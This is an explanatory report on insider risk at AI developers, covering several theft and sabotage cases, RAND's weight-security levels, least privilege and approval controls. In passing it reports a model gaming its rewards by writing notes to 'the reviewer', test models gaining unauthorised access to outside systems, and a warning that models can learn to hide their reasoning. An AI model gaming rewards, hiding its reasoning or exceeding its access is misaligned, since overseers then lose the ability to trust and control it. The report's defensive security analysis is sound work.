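# Insider access to AI models during development: operator error, unauthorised scripts and how to reduce the risks

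## Who has insider access to an AI model, and what it allows

An insider is a person with authorised access to an AI developer's systems, whether as an employee, a contractor or an outside tester. Insiders who build and test a model have permissions that ordinary users lack, which security specialists call privileged access. An engineer at the company behind a chatbot, for example, may be able to change what the next version learns, stop its training halfway, copy the files that make it up, or run it with its safeguards off.

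Insiders can cause harm without intending to. A wrong setting, an unread script or an unreported warning sign can do the same damage as sabotage or theft. The extent of the damage depends on the stage of the model's development and on who holds which permissions at that stage.

### From training data to internal use

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. Later they give it tasks and reward good results, which is called reinforcement learning. A task and its scoring rule together are called a training environment.

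Engineers collect and filter the training text, contractors write and grade examples, and researchers build the training environments, so all of them can alter what the model learns from. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, environments have owners who test and fix them, and human reviewers rule on those that automated monitors flag, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A careless scoring rule that rewards cheating can teach the model to cheat, and a malicious insider could plant the same defect. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoned data and tampered environments among the ways to sabotage a model's successors, and warns that such damage can compound and be hard to detect.

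Researchers and engineers share the training code, which determines which data enter training, how the scoring works and what the automatic grader sees. Anyone with permission to change it can affect every later run (one execution of a training or test job), even with a tiny change. By April 2026 Anthropic had found that misconfigurations had let a fraction of its runs train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers try hard to avoid this because a model rewarded for its visible reasoning may learn to hide its actual reasoning.

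Read-only access to the code also matters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the know-how behind AI progress is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can reveal this know-how in a conference talk or a chat with a friend, without copying any files.

Operators are the insiders who run, configure or watch training, tests or agents. They control the training run: they launch it, pause it, change its settings and restart it. A wrong setting at launch may waste days of computing, or produce a model with a fault that is discovered only much later. Operators are also usually the first who could notice an anomaly, which is unexpected behaviour by a model, system or colleague. If they let the run continue, the model goes on learning whatever caused the anomaly.

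The training system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment, which makes some mistakes reversible. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was gaming its rewards. It had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Staff discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the habit began.

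Anyone who copies a checkpoint has a working model, but few people need to be able to copy one. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most uses of a model do not require permission to read its full weights, since staff can work through an interface that doesn't give them the file. Many more people need to know the architecture, the design that the weights fit into. The weights of a leading model also take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to detect than a stolen idea.

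The list of people with access tends to grow. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes what security specialists call privilege creep, in which employees change jobs inside an organisation and keep the access rights of the old job. This leaves them with standing access, which they hold all the time rather than only for a particular task. A security drive that Anthropic began in April 2026 cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights. It sensibly covered automated accounts as well as human ones, because a script can do whatever its account permits.

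Staff and outside organisations then test what the model can do, including dangerous things. A public model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters block others, so a test of the public version would partly measure the refusals. Developers therefore also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Many tests set the model up as an agent that can use tools, for example to run commands on a computer. The tester places it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep code from reaching other systems, but the isolation depends on the tester configuring it correctly. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment.

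A developer's own staff use its new model to write and review code and to analyse experiments. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count their insiders by type of access: those who can query an internal model, those who can fine-tune it, and those who can reach its weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, can remove the model's safety behaviour. Even someone who can only query a model may do so through an agent that has permission to change company code. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the rest, so it evidently considers that mistake realistic.

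### Two definitions of an insider

The wider of two common definitions comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body that helps agencies set up programmes against harm from within. Its guide for organisations of all sizes, *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), defines an insider as any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources, and the insider threat as the risk that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The insider need not be malicious, and Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) add in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the insider may even believe the act is righteous or harmless. The definition covers both an engineer who sells a model's weights and one who leaves them in an unprotected folder.

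Paul Martin, a British specialist in personnel security, uses a narrower definition. He and Mercer define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The organisation shows trust by granting access, and the insider betrays it by exploiting that access, or intending to, in a way that can cause harm. By this definition, most employees never become insiders.

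Martin counts accidental betrayals of trust as well as deliberate ones. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, he writes that insiders betray trust "whether deliberately or unwittingly", and CREST makes the same point in *Ten top tips on insider risk*, a digest of his textbook. The Task Force's fact sheet refers to someone who "misuses or betrays" access, so the two definitions differ over who counts as an insider but hardly at all over intent. Unwitting betrayal is still a strained idea, because "exploiting" one's access describes a thief far better than a tired operator who picked the wrong configuration file.

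The Task Force's wording also has two gaps. Read literally, it covers only people *with* access, which leaves out a former employee who remembers the training methods, although the same guide warns that people can do just as much damage in the 30 to 90 days after they leave. *Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, includes anyone who *had* access and explicitly names contractors and vendors. The Task Force also ties the threat to the *use* of access, and a person who sees something alarming and stays silent has not obviously used theirs. The British definition is better on this point. Since May 2023 NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, has defined insider risk as the likelihood and impact of harm from an insider's "action or inaction". NPSA dropped its previous definition, which covered only people who exploited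 their access or intended to, partly because its research showed that unintentional acts by people with legitimate access also cause harm.

Martin objects to the British change because he fears that careless use of the wide definition could give staff the message that no one can be trusted, though he grants in the RUSI commentary that its logic is sound. That is a fair warning about how to talk to employees, but the wide definition is still more practical for designing procedures. A developer has to decide who may open the weights before anyone has betrayed anything, and Martin's label applies only once a person has begun to misbehave or to plan it. Calling a slip a betrayal also gives the person who made it a reason to keep quiet.

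Martin and Mercer, and Pistillo and colleagues, would extend the idea of an insider to AI models, which are also given access and can do harm with it. Human access still matters, because a person chose the model's permissions and started it.

### Four routes to harm and three outcomes

Insider access can lead to harm in several ways, which call for different precautions. The most familiar is deliberate misuse, in which an insider steals or sabotages a model, or uses it for a purpose the developer forbids. They may do this for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of someone outside the organisation. Vetting and limits on what one person can do alone are the natural defences.

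A setup mistake involves no bad intent. The operator means to run a permitted test but gets a detail wrong, such as a network setting or a scoring rule. Vetting employees does not prevent these mistakes, because loyal employees make them as readily as anyone else. Checking the configuration before the run starts helps.

Running unchecked code is a different failure, because the person may have configured everything correctly and still not know what the code will do. An unauthorised script is code that someone runs on a developer's systems without the approval the developer's rules require, whether a person or a model wrote it. Models now write much of the code at AI companies, so an operator can easily launch a program that no human has read. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know the policy and choose to ignore it, from accident, where they cause a risk by mistake. Running a script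 without review can be either, and the distinction affects how a manager responds but not what the script does.

The last route is failing to report an anomaly. An operator sees a strange result, assumes that it is a glitch or that a colleague has dealt with it, and carries on. The original fault may have been small and someone else's, but it can grow while it goes unreported. This can happen even with a formal review. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

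Delaney and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes of insider access. The first is sabotage of AI research and development, in which someone corrupts the training, tests or safety research that later models depend on. The second is direct misuse, in which someone inside the company uses a model for a catastrophic purpose, such as a large cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. The third is theft of the weights, which takes the model out of the developer's control, so the thief can remove its safeguards and use it freely.

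They had deliberate harm in mind and proposed that developers report on the means, motive and opportunity for it. Two of the outcomes have close accidental counterparts. Accidental training on the chain of thought damages a safety property much as a saboteur might. RAND's list of ways for an attacker to reach weights includes incorrect configuration and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. An honest engineer can create either by mistake. Misuse is harder to commit by accident, though an agent that a tester fails to contain can still harm outsiders.

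The outcomes also differ in how far a developer can undo them. If staff notice a corrupted training run in time, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

### Why access before release matters

Unreleased models deserve separate attention, partly because they may be stronger than anything the public can use. Delaney and colleagues recount that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The interval has shortened in some cases, and outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release. Other models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model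 2"* (2026). The gap may have been modest, since Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company describing the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards. Testers need helpful-only models, but an insider who can reach one has no refusals to overcome. People other than the testers sometimes get access too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block biological requests. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for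 several weeks.

Delaney and colleagues argue that the danger to assess is the extra risk insider access adds beyond that of models anyone can already buy access to. If an internal model is only slightly more capable than public ones and refuses just as reliably, access to it gives an insider little extra. They also doubt that outsiders could steal an internal model's weights more easily than a public model's. Special care is therefore most justified for internal models that are much more capable than public ones or have their safeguards turned off.

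Finally, unreleased models get less scrutiny. Customers, independent researchers and journalists find many faults in a public model within days, but they can't examine one that exists only inside a company. The law does little to make up for this. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, published in July 2026, described California's SB 53, then the only state law of its kind in effect. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but they may do so privately. It sets no minimum standard for their precautions, and a single adviser in the governor's emergency services office reviews the reports. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but they will not have to judge whether the plan is adequate.

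## Deliberate misuse of access, and how staff are vetted

Deliberate misuse is the best publicly documented route to harm, because it sometimes leads to court cases. Four cases at AI developers are known in some detail. Only one has led to a criminal conviction, so much of what follows relies on claims by a company or a prosecutor.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of its supercomputing data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of this information to a personal cloud account. The subjects listed in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* include Google's own AI chips, a custom network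 card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine, but not model weights. The files would help someone build a computer for training AI models, and Ding was telling investors that he could build one. By early 2023 he was running his own AI company in China while still working for Google.

Google did not notice Ding's uploads for about a year and a half. According to the original indictment, its staff detected a further upload in early December 2023 and questioned him. He told them that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Later that month he downloaded the files he had uploaded earlier from his cloud account to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks after that. Google learned only after his resignation that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched his older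 network activity and found the year of uploads. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern had used Ding's identification card while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office.

Google evidently had some kind of alarm, since the December upload set it off. No alarm caught the earlier copying, and Google did not routinely review past logs after a first warning, which would have taken an afternoon.

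A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that, while copying, Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

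The judge described the theft in ways that are hard to reconcile. He called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort". The August description is more worrying for anyone running a security programme, because it means that even a disorganised thief had eighteen months to carry out the theft.

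### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, publicly accused an intern of maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. The intern, a postgraduate student on a team that researched AI models, could write code that the team's training runs used. ByteDance sued in a Beijing court, alleging that the intern had tampered with code and seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and an apology. The intern has reportedly denied the allegations.

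ByteDance said the interference took place in June and July 2024, and it dismissed the intern in August after an internal investigation. It said its commercial models had not been harmed, and that online rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

Training jobs can crash or give poor results for innocent reasons, and researchers are used to this, so a team can go several weeks without recognising sabotage. If the company's account is right, the missing safeguard was a second person's review of an intern's changes before they reached code that colleagues' runs relied on.

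### Grok's instructions at xAI

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has twice blamed an employee for changing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Changing these instructions doesn't require retraining the model or having access to its weights. A few lines of text can change what the model tells millions of people within minutes.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the required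 review.

Users noticed both incidents, and in May they did so within hours. That was fast compared with the other cases, but it depended on the effects being public and bizarre. xAI already had a review rule in May, but nothing enforced it. Afterwards the company promised to block unreviewed changes, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the prompts so that outsiders could spot alterations. No court has examined either incident, and the only account of who did what comes from xAI.

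### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to the one charge against him, intercepting oral communications, and no court has ruled on the facts. His job gave him access to the building and to a staff AI tool that could search internal information. He was not entitled to use the executive conference room, which only executives and their assistants could book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

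Prosecutors allege that on or about 28 September 2026 he plugged a small $24 recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of the television in that room. ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports their claim that he had repeatedly asked the staff tool beforehand about meeting rooms, calendars, the whereabouts of senior leaders and meetings with outside partners. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that he looked up a visit by Saudi communications officials on 9 September and later asked for any internal context about it, such as Slack messages.

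If the allegation is true, he did not have to break into any system. A few years ago, someone who wanted the same information would have had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. A search tool that works with its user's permissions removes that small obstacle, even if it finds only what the user could have found alone.

OpenAI's security staff found the recorder on 30 September, during what Antena 3 describes as a routine check. The eavesdropping had apparently gone on for about three weeks by then. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors described dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, and in early October it filmed Alfozan apparently looking behind the television. The company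 says it used its own AI to identify him. It fired him on 9 October, the day of his arrest, and reported no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

The most obvious gap was physical, since an engineer with no reason to be in the room could allegedly walk in and reach the back of the television. Another gap was wide internal access. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone who could open the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the main one does not contain the model weights.

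American officials have presented the case as a matter of national security. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* reports that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family was urging Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. In November, however, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the bail hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, but the judge released him on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The defence describes Alfozan as an over-curious tinkerer. The trial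 is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a later date.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

These insiders were discovered because they left something for others to find, such as a device behind a television or a chatbot talking nonsense in public. Martin and Mercer warn in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that the most skilled insiders may never be found. An engineer who memorised a training method and took it to a rival would leave no such trace, and neither would one who made a single safety test slightly easier to pass. The known cases are therefore good evidence of how detection fails, but they can't show how common misuse is or what the typical offender is like.

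The sample is also limited to cases that became public. A company that catches an employee can dismiss them quietly, and ByteDance commented only after rumours had spread online. Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the director of the FBI describes protecting American AI as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. A theft that seems to involve a foreign state is therefore more likely to reach court than the same theft for a local competitor.

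### Personnel security, from hiring to departure

Martin and Mercer divide the protective measures by timing. Some, chiefly screening (also called vetting), come before the organisation decides to trust a person. Others, which practitioners call aftercare, provide continuing attention after it has granted access. Both depend on foundations such as governance, which means that somebody is in charge of the whole and has the authority to act. The last step is to withdraw access when the person leaves.

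**Checks before hiring.** A commercial background check usually confirms a candidate's identity, qualifications, previous jobs and criminal record. It would probably have found little in any of these cases. Ding joined Google in 2019, and his talks with a Chinese start-up began around June 2022. Alfozan had degrees from MIT and Berkeley, five years' experience at Meta and permanent residence in the United States. ByteDance said its intern acted out of resentment over how the team shared its resources, a grievance that arose after the intern was hired.

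A fuller check would also cover outside interests. Alfozan was openly listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. Such a post is lawful, and many engineers advise investors, so it would have justified little more than a conversation about conflicts of interest. Screening is still useful because it can catch a false identity, an invented career or an undeclared second employer, and rejected candidates never become cases.

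**Aftercare** means the company keeps checking on staff once they have access. Staff declare outside jobs, managers watch for signs that someone is angry or in trouble, the company checks people again when they move to more sensitive work, and security staff look into unusual copying or searching.

Ding's case had the most warning signs. He had undisclosed roles at two companies, he was meeting investors in China, and someone was using his badge at an office he was not in. A rule requiring staff to declare outside jobs would have let Google act on the first undeclared one without having to prove theft, though it would not have stopped Ding from hiding his. Comparing badge records with his login locations would have shown that he was elsewhere when his badge was used.

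The signs in Alfozan's case were more ambiguous. A product engineer who keeps asking about executives' calendars and visiting ministers is behaving oddly for the job. But Alfozan moved in Saudi technology circles, and the Saudi communications minister reportedly attended a round table he hosted, so he might have had an innocent reason to be curious. A security officer who saw the queries should have asked him about them rather than drawing conclusions from the queries alone.

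At ByteDance, an alert manager might have noticed the intern's resentment, though many interns are unhappy about computing time and do no more than complain. Aftercare is far too slow to stop a change like the one at xAI, which took effect in minutes. Only a technical barrier, such as a system that refuses any change until a second person approves it, is fast enough.

There is also little evidence behind aftercare. Martin and Mercer admit that many personnel security customs have little solid basis, and that practitioners struggle to find valid signs of an emerging insider. A manager with a checklist of suspicious traits should treat a match only as a reason to talk to someone, never as proof.

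When someone leaves, the company should close their accounts, cancel their building pass, replace any passwords or keys they shared, and take back equipment. It should find the automated jobs that run under their account, since these keep the account's permissions after the person has gone. It should also review what the person copied in recent months. Given the National Insider Threat Task Force's warning about recent leavers, the company should do all this on the person's last day rather than at the end of the quarter.

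Google closed Ding's accounts too late to protect the files, which had been in his personal storage for months. Its review of his past activity did uncover the theft. If Google had done the review after the first alarm in early December, it could have acted before he moved the files to his own computer.

Alfozan's plans show how an employee could leave without going through the exit procedure. He was due to fly to Riyadh on 12 October on a one-way ticket. His lawyers say he bought it for about two months of paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to Saudi*). Prosecutors describe notes suggesting that he meant to collect his devices before leaving the company. Whichever account is true, going on leave does not normally trigger an exit procedure. Developers could suspend sensitive access during any long absence and restore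 it on return. This would not disadvantage employees on genuine leave, but it also would not recover recordings that someone had already taken home.

### Objections to watching staff

Employees reasonably dislike an employer reading their messages and asking about their private lives. Employers can best address this by monitoring only sensitive company systems, telling staff what the monitoring covers, and recording who opened or copied what rather than everything staff write. This would have been enough to expose Ding, because his uploads and badge records were on Google's own systems.

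According to the complaint in the Alfozan case, prompts about building and hiding a recorder came from a chatbot account associated with his wife. The complaint does not name the chatbot, but this raises a problem specific to AI companies, which may hold private conversations that their own employees and their families have had as customers. A developer should set out in writing, before it has a suspect, who may access such accounts, on what evidence and with whose approval.

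Suspicion by nationality is a more serious danger, because both men whom prosecutors have charged are foreign nationals. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything" (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). Treating nationality as a warning sign is not justified, even if some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad and a company would be foolish to ignore it, as those who favour closer scrutiny can argue. Prosecutors' priorities inflate the share of foreigners among known cases, and the judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that he had set out to help the Chinese government.

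Under a fairer procedure, the company asks all staff with sensitive access the same questions about outside work, investments and contacts with any government, and acts on their answers or their failure to answer. It also gives them a safe way to report an approach from a foreign official. An engineer who expects to be suspected for reporting an approach will not report it, and the company will lose its best chance of learning about it.

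Some worry that security will damage the trust that research depends on. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion leads to breakthroughs. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a commercial concern, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition.

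According to Reuters' sources, however, some OpenAI staff were raising concerns about lax security with its leaders and board even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. Feeling singled out probably damages trust more than the existence of controls does. Limiting everyone's access to what their tasks require doesn't imply that anyone is under suspicion, as reading one person's messages does. Monitoring can also frighten people out of admitting mistakes, so reports of honest errors should go to different staff from those who investigate theft.

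Finally, critics are right that commercial background checks are too weak to be worth much. A government vetting someone for secret work can interview their acquaintances, examine their finances and consult intelligence files. A company mostly buys records, which may be incomplete for someone who has lived in several countries and contain almost nothing about a student. This is more a reason not to rely on the checks than a reason to skip them. A clean report means that nobody found a problem in the records, so a developer should not give a new employee access to the most sensitive systems on that basis alone. It can start people with narrow access and widen it as their work requires.

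## Limiting what one person can do alone

Vetting cannot identify everyone who will misuse their access, and it does not stop loyal engineers from making mistakes. A developer therefore also has to limit how much harm any one person can do. The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions required for its task.

To put the rule into practice, the developer first lists the sensitive actions, identifies who can take each one, and removes standing access. It then grants access by task and for a fixed time, requires a second person to authorise the most dangerous actions, logs every action to a named person, and limits how much data can leave. The order matters because a company that starts with approvals, before it knows who can do what, will probably leave some people with a way round them.

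### Five levels of security for model weights

How strict the controls should be depends on whom they have to stop. RAND (2024) set out five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands concerning insiders |
|---|---|---|
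| SL1 | Amateurs | Permissions that follow broad job roles; no shared accounts; a log of which account opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers, never on laptops; access only for relevant staff, which can mean a whole development team; a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access; no permanent access; two approvers for changes to sensitive code; a security review before any sensitive action |
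| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A 24-hour wait before approval of changes to the code that controls access to the weights; hardware limits on outgoing data; reliability checks like those for nuclear weapons staff |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; at most 50 gigabytes a month leaves the isolated network |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3. RAND states that SL2 does not cover them and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a developer's claim to meet SL2 does not cover threats from its own staff. SL3 limits how many people may have each type of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights if the system restricts the output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

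These numbers come from expert judgement, not from counts of thefts prevented. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the other levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

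The levels are meant only to stop people from taking the weights. A developer could meet a high level and still leave one engineer able to quietly change a reward or switch off a filter, so the developer has to apply the same controls to those actions separately.

### Listing sensitive actions and counting who can take them

The list should name actions, not just files, because one researcher may need only to run a model while another has to copy it. Any developer's list should include copying weights, changing training code or rewards, switching off safeguards, and opening network access. Some combinations of these actions should have their own entries. OpenAI reported that in a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, models running with reduced safeguards gained internet access and reached other organisations' systems.

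Changes to testing tools are easy to overlook. In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, three people familiar with OpenAI said that staff often modified internal tools such as sandboxes for their own work, and that the company did not always test those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

The list also has to cover every model inside the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on leading developers, recommends an inventory that includes versions without safeguards and models that researchers have trained to misbehave. These models may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger security, because nobody plans to release them.

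A long list slows research and creates so many requests that approvers stop reading them, a problem covered in a later section. One reasonable rule is to leave an action off the list if the team would notice a mistake and could undo it within a day. Changing a setting in a small experiment can therefore stay off the list, but copying weights to an outside server clearly belongs on it. The list needs revision if an incident or near miss involves an action that is not on it, or if nobody has edited it since the last model.

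An access list can greatly understate how many people can take each action. The count should also include administrators who can grant themselves access and anyone who can edit a script that runs under a privileged account. If a researcher leaves a copy of a checkpoint on a server, everyone who can open that server also has access to the model. At SL2, RAND asks developers either to prevent such stray copies or to search the network for them regularly.

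The security team does the counting, which requires very little work from researchers. If the company cannot produce a number within a day or two, or if different teams produce different numbers, the company does not yet control the access.

### Granting access for a task

Someone with standing access can misuse it at any time, even long after the work that justified it has ended. Old permissions are also becoming easier for attackers to find. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lists "forgotten permissions" among the long-standing gaps that AI models make easier to find.

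Removing all standing access on one day is quick, but it is likely to break automated jobs that depend on old permissions. Letting permissions expire unless their holders renew them is slower but less disruptive, and RAND asks for periodic renewal at SL3.

These limits disrupt research most at night and on weekends. If a training run fails at 3 a.m. and the operator on duty cannot restart it, thousands of processors stand idle until someone with permission is available. Developers can keep an emergency account for such cases that alerts the security team whenever someone uses it. If staff use it every week, they effectively have standing access again, probably because the ordinary process is too slow.

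From then on, staff request the access they need. A good request specifies the model, task and end date, and the system withdraws the permission automatically on that date. Shorter access periods are safer but interrupt work more often. A few hours may be enough to copy a checkpoint, while a research project may need several weeks.

The developer also chooses what kind of access to give. RAND describes several ways for staff to work on a model without being able to take it away. They can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, which is enough for ordinary use and much fine-tuning. They can run any code on a machine that lets very little data out. Or they can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

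These arrangements are hardest on interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings. RAND acknowledges that popular software for interpretability research and debugging needs full access to the weights. Much interpretability research aims to make models safer, so a developer that tightens access without paying for new tools may weaken its own safety work.

Managers should be suspicious if nearly every access request is for the longest period and widest scope allowed, since the approver has probably stopped checking requests against the task. It is a worse sign if colleagues use each other's logged-in sessions, because this means they find the approval process slow enough to bypass.

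### Two-person authorisation

Some actions are too dangerous for one person to take even with a valid grant. Two-person authorisation requires a second, independent person to approve them. At SL3, RAND asks for several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to authorise any copying of the full weights and agree in advance how many copies there will be.

A review rule works only if the system enforces it. xAI had one in May 2025, and someone changed Grok's instructions anyway. RAND warns about a "force submit" feature and about people who edit files directly instead of using the usual tool. The 24-hour wait at SL4 prevents someone who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing a change on one and approving it from another in a single night.

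Software cannot easily check whether the second person is independent. A junior engineer may not feel able to refuse the head of the team, and two friends who always approve each other's work are not much better a safeguard than one person. The developer can pick the approver at random from a qualified group, but this takes more time because someone new to the project has to understand the change before judging it. An AI agent that the requester controls should not count as the second person.

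The main drawback of requiring a second person's approval is delay. A researcher may try a dozen scoring rules in a day, and waiting for approval each time would make that pace impossible. A sensible compromise is to let researchers change small experiments alone and to require approval once a change reaches the main training run or code that other teams share. If the second person approves changes within a few seconds, or hasn't refused any in several months, they have probably stopped reading them.

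### What headcount and approval are worth

Giving fewer people access to the weights can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of doing something seriously wrong with it, independently of the others. Among 300 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Among 30 people, it is about 3%.

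Now suppose that every such act needs a second person's approval, and that approvers stop half of the wrong requests. Each person's chance of causing harm falls to 0.05%, which brings the yearly risk to about 14% for 300 people and 1.5% for 30. If approvers always agree, each person's chance stays at 0.1% and the totals at 26% and 3%, but the approval step still delays work. The risk may even rise if people take less care because they expect someone else to check.

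If each of *n* people has a yearly chance *p* of making a wrong request, and approvers stop a share *s* of those requests, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))ⁿ. By this formula, approvers would have to stop about nine in ten wrong requests to reduce the risk as much as cutting the group from 300 people to 30.

The 0.1% figure is made up, and the known cases of misuse are too biased a sample to supply a better one. The calculation also overstates how much a smaller group reduces mistakes. Fewer people with access means fewer potential thieves, but the number of mistakes depends more on how often people do the work. If 30 people do all the work that 300 used to do, each may have ten times as many chances to make a mistake, which would bring the yearly risk back to about 26%. A developer can prevent more mistakes by reducing the number of sensitive actions,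 or by having approvers who read carefully, than by giving fewer people access.

### Logging actions and limiting what leaves

A log entry should name the person who acted, or who started the script or agent that acted. Shared accounts make this impossible, and the OpenAI incident covered in a later section involved a shared credential.

Someone also has to read the log. Google reconstructed Linwei Ding's uploads only when it searched his past network activity, after he had resigned. At SL3, RAND asks for staff to check samples by hand while software looks for unusual patterns. At SL4, it asks for an alert whenever anyone does something outside a short list of well-understood uses. These checks don't slow research much. Their main drawbacks are that they take security staff's time and reduce trust if the log captures what employees write as well as what they open. A log will be of little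 use after a theft if the security team cannot tell who was responsible for each entry, so a manager can test it by picking twenty entries at random and asking the team.

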